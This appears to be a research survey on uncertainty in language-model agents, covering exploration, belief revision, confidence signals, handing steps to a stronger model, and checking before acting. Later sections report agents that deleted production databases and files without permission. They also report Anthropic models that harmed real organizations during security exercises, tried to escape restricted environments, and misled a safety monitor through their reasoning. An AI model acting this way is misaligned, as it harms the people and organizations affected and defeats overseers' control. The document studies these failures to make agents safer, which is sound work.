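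Akke and colleagues conclude that the models intended to explore but couldn't, because they were unable to tell which combinations were uncertain. Giving the models a tool that estimated each combination's average result and uncertainty moved their choices about halfway towards those of the uncertainty-seeking methods. When the past results were also removed from the prompt, so that a model could learn only through the tool, the models chose combinations about as uncertain as those chosen by posterior sampling. Some of that change may be due to the tool, which then did more of the selecting. But the models' stated intentions also matched their choices better than before.

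A model might stay near its past results because it gives too much weight to its prior beliefs or too much to the data. To find out which, Akke and colleagues tested whether the models' revisions were predictable. A rational agent that expects its estimate to rise tomorrow should raise it today, so it should never be able to predict the direction of its next revision. The models failed this test in a way consistent with overreacting to a few noisy measurements. They revised their estimates further than the new evidence justified, and about three times as far after the first batch of results as after later ones.

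It is less clear that the lack of exploration did harm. No version of the language models beat the best statistical method on average, but language models did beat it on two of the seven tasks, which involved solar-cell materials and self-assembling peptides. Removing the past results made the choices more exploratory without detectably changing the scores. Where good combinations lie close together, searching near the best one so far is sensible.

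Other studies disagree about how well language models explore. Akke and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which Claude 3.5 designed large molecules better than established search methods, which the researchers took as a sign that the model balanced exploration and exploitation. They also cite a 2025 study in which open-source models did no worse when the experimental results were shuffled, which suggested that the models weren't using the feedback. Akke and colleagues suggest instead that the models' proposals cluster around the combinations in the prompt, which stay the same when the results are shuffled. On simpler repeated choices, further training with reinforcement learning has narrowed the gap between the exploration strategies models can describe and the choices they make.

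### How a guess becomes a premise

A language-model agent can lose track of its uncertainty when one step passes only its conclusion to the next. If an early step assigns a probability of 0.6 to answer A and 0.4 to answer B but passes on only "A", the agent may try to explain away later evidence against A in the next step.

In *LProp*, Shi and colleagues propose passing on the alternatives as well. The earlier step hands over a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and a compressed copy of the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, a small trained network revises the weights:

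new weight ∝ [(1 − α) × old weight + α × weight from the new evidence] × exp(ρ).

Here α sets how far the new evidence replaces the inherited weights, and ρ is a correction for each answer. In an example with α = 0.5 and no correction, the new evidence favors B over A by 0.8 to 0.2. If the agent inherited weights of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, it now has 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so it switches to B. If it inherited A as a certainty, it now has 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so it keeps the wrong answer.

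Shi and colleagues tested LProp with two small models on four sets of questions, and it gave the most accurate answers in all eight combinations. On one set of yes/no questions, it scored 83 out of 100 with the model Qwen3-8B, compared with 79 for the best of four other methods. It also used the fewest tokens, the units of text a model processes. These results support the claim that a later step can correct more mistakes if earlier steps pass on the alternatives. But the tests only involved answering questions, so they don't show whether an agent with real tools would act more safely.

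A simpler remedy is to have the agent report a confidence score and stop when the score is low. This works only if the scores predict failure, and the usual ones do so poorly. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, tested three standard measures on simulated customer-service tasks. The measures' ability to distinguish failed runs from successful ones ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.47 to 0.66 for Kimi-K2.5, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

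*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Agents were also overconfident late in long runs, but averaging over the whole run hid this. The paper points out that accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. An agent that is right 90 per cent of the time at each of ten steps will get all ten right 35 per cent of the time if its errors are independent, but 90 per cent if they always occur together. Since each step builds on the agent's earlier output, its errors are seldom independent.

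### Handing uncertain steps to a stronger model

Even a weak signal can be useful if acting on it costs little. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) paired a small language model with a larger, more expensive one. The small model proposed each action, and a program used that model's own probabilities to calculate how improbable the proposal's wording was. If the result exceeded a threshold, the large model chose the action instead. The threshold was set to target five such handovers per task.

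| Who chooses the actions | Household tasks completed | Key-and-door puzzles completed |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (Qwen3-80B) | 68% | 86% |
| Small model, with random steps handed to GPT-5.2 | 77% | 93% |
| Small model, with uncertain steps handed to GPT-5.2 | 81% | 95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% |

On the household tasks, handing about 15 per cent of the steps to GPT-5.2 matched its performance alone at roughly a third of the cost ($16 against $45). On the puzzles, the pair did worse than GPT-5.2 alone. In both cases, random handovers achieved more than two thirds of the improvement, so most of it came from using the stronger model at all. The uncertainty signal added a few points more in every pairing that Piatrashyn and colleagues tried.

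Late handovers are a weakness when mistakes are permanent. On the household tasks, most handovers came near the end, because the small model became uncertain after it had already gone wrong. If an agent deletes the wrong folder early in a task, a handover near the end does little to help.

The larger model also receives the same observations as the small one. It may reason better about them, but it has no new information about the world. In the theory of learning with a mentor, the helper knows which actions are safe, but GPT-5.2 may make the same mistaken assumption as the small model. In that case, only checking the world itself would reveal the mistake.

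### Checking before committing

*SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) gives an example of such a check. A user asks an agent to remove temporary files and send a note saying it has finished. The agent's memory lists a folder as disposable and gives an address for the note. But the folder may since have become a link to shared results, or the address may be out of date. An agent that assumes its memory is right deletes the folder and sends the note. Checking who owns the folder and whether it is a link would settle whether to delete it, and looking up the recipient would settle where to send the note. Asking the user "are you sure?" might not settle either question.

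SafeCommit turns this into a rule. The agent lists possible situations, scores each by how badly it fits the evidence, and discards those that score above a cutoff. The designers set the cutoff on past cases so that the true situation stays on the list at least 95 per cent of the time. The agent then acts only if the action is safe in every remaining situation. Otherwise it runs the check it expects to remove the most obstacles relative to the resources required, and if no check is worthwhile it defers or asks a person. The agent can act unsafely only if the true situation is missing from the list, so the probability of an unsafe action is at most 5 per cent.

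Akewar and Ranjan compared this rule with simpler ones in a simulation. Each case had three to six possible situations and three actions, and the evidence was sometimes outdated, contradictory or planted by an attacker.

| Rule | Unsafe action | Task completed | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the best-supported situation | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0% |
| Stop if the leading situations score too closely | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% |
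| Check one situation at random, then act on the best remaining one | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0% |
| Act only if safe in every remaining situation, without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 52.8% |
| The same, with targeted checks | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |

Caution without checks prevents nearly all unsafe actions but leaves more than half the tasks undone. Even a random check prevents most unsafe actions, and a targeted check cuts the remainder by nearly half. This takes only about one check for every two tasks.

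The stopping rule based on close scores did badly because misleading evidence can make the wrong situation score well above the others. Confidence thresholds in general have the same weakness.

The simulation contained no language model. Akewar and Ranjan present it as a test of the mechanism and warn against expecting effects of the same size in deployed agents. The program supplied the list of possible situations, the checks always gave correct answers, and the safe actions for each situation were specified in advance. A real agent would have to think of the situations itself. When Akewar and Ranjan left the true situation off the list in about 10 per cent of cases, unsafe actions rose from 2.6 to 10.1 per cent, and checking could not recover the missing situation.

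The 5 per cent limit also applies to each decision separately, so twenty independent decisions at that limit could have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one unsafe action.

### Three deletions

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, whose software runs car rental businesses. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the company's founder, Crane, identifies the agent as Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single command to the hosting company deleted both the database and the backups stored with it. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into an obstacle.

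The agent encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do. It probably assumed that only the staging copy used the volume. It could have asked Crane, or run a read-only query to see which systems used the volume and where its backups were. Either would have taken minutes at most, while the outage lasted 30 hours. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that PocketOS recovered its data two days later. According to Particle.news' *AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the host has since added a delay before deletions to give people time to reverse a mistake.

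When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying, had broken a rule against destructive actions without permission, and should have asked first. This is weak evidence of what led to the deletion, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation from the record of events, just as an outsider could. Many readers nonetheless took it as a confession. The explanation fits either an agent that was wrongly sure the deletion was harmless or one that registered the possibility of harm and deleted anyway.

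Two later cases also depended on a fact that the agent could have looked up. In July, Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported that Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a working database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In September, a developer lost 48,000 files, allegedly because Claude Code deleted them in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to a folder that was really a link to another folder. A command that follows such a link can delete the files in that other folder. This is almost exactly Akewar and Ranjan's example, and the check they describe would have caught it.

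Press reports can't show how often agents make this mistake, because the press doesn't cover agents that check before acting. They also can't show whether an agent had a wrong belief or disregarded the risk. Finding that out requires running the same agent again with different evidence.

### When the simulation was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own models took harmful actions against real organizations during security exercises. Each model had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In July, the company had said that the models seemed to act this way because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation, saying that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

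Anthropic restarted the models from chosen points in the records, edited the evidence they saw, and counted how often they carried on. Stronger signs of reality should have stopped a model that was simply too sure that nothing was real. A reckless model might have changed what it wrote in response to those signs while still carrying on.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published harmful software in a public repository. In replays starting just before it committed to this plan, adding signs that the target was real made the model more likely to write that it might be, from about 11 per cent of runs to 88 per cent. It still took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs, the same as without those signs. It stopped using the original route only when a line stated outright that it had reached a real system on the public internet, and it then stopped in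 every run. In 22 per cent of those runs, it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Mythos 5 also misread its evidence. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the earlier history, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such signs in about 1 per cent of its steps. In incomplete learning, an agent keeps a wrong world model because its data fit it, but Mythos 5 kept its wrong world model even though most of the data contradicted it.

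The order of events suggests that the model had both faults. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88 per cent of answers. That figure fell to about 15 per cent by step 250 of nearly 1,900, and was close to zero when the model published the software. The model went ahead while it could still recognize the danger, which points to recklessness, and its doubts then faded even as the evidence for them grew.

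In one exchange, Mythos 5 wrote that it would not take the step if its target were real, then put the chance that the target was real at 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, a planner that averages over the possibilities would continue only if the harm in the real case were less than 19 times the benefit in the simulated one. When asked why it was continuing, the model lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 per cent or less, without comparing the harm with the benefit. Across all such exchanges, it reverted to complete certainty 56 per cent of the time and stopped or reduced its actions 7 per cent of the time.

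Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company had agreed to take part. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed its behavior. The model engaged with the target in 67 per cent of replays with the record and 69 per cent without it. A notice that access was not permitted cut this to 23 per cent, mostly harmless reading, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Its behavior therefore depended on whether it believed it had permission, but it raised that question in only 1.5 per cent of replays, although asking would have been easy.

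An unreleased research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and concluded that it was in a complete replica. The original model counted 31 per cent of the evidence as signs that the internet was real, while a fresh copy counted 66 per cent of the same evidence that way. So an agent can investigate thoroughly and still reach the wrong conclusion if it interprets the results to suit its existing plan.

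The replays don't rule out that Mythos 5 was acting on its best guess. A planner that uses only its most probable model would also write that the target might be real and carry on, as long as it thought a simulation was more likely. To tell this apart from recklessness, replays would need to record the model's estimate of the probability that the target is real when it acts, and vary both the evidence and the size of the possible harm. A best-guess planner should stop once it thinks the target is more likely real than not, regardless of the size of the harm. A cautious planner should stop earlier, and earlier still when the possible harm is greater, while a reckless one would continue even if it thought the target was 90 per cent likely to be real.

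Anthropic's other replays show that the agent's circumstances strongly affect whether it stops. A reminder of the limits of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of runs if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent if it came three turns earlier. When the research model had an explicit option to end a broken task without penalty, it always used that option within four turns of finding that its original target had gone. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times but couldn't, because the command to do so did not work.

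Mythos 5's certainty also affected a monitor meant to supervise it. The monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the model's actions when it read only the actions, but about 1 per cent when it also read the model's reasoning. The reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

Newer models do better in Anthropic's simulated versions of these situations. In one, the agent could succeed only by going outside the stated limits of a security exercise. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In ordinary programming and data tasks that the agent could complete only by breaking out of its restricted environment, Mythos 5 attempted to escape 59 per cent of the time, Opus 5 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 0 per cent.

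Anthropic cautions that an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The newer models acted harmfully only after writing that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in these tests, so the results can't show what the models would do if they were wrong.

Training may have contributed to the problem and can also reduce it. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, which may make its models too ready to assume that they are in one. The company also excluded some tasks from Mythos 5's final training. These tasks were impossible to complete properly and rewarded the model for accepting this. A version trained with a broader set of such tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale where 1 is best, compared with 4.1 for the released model.
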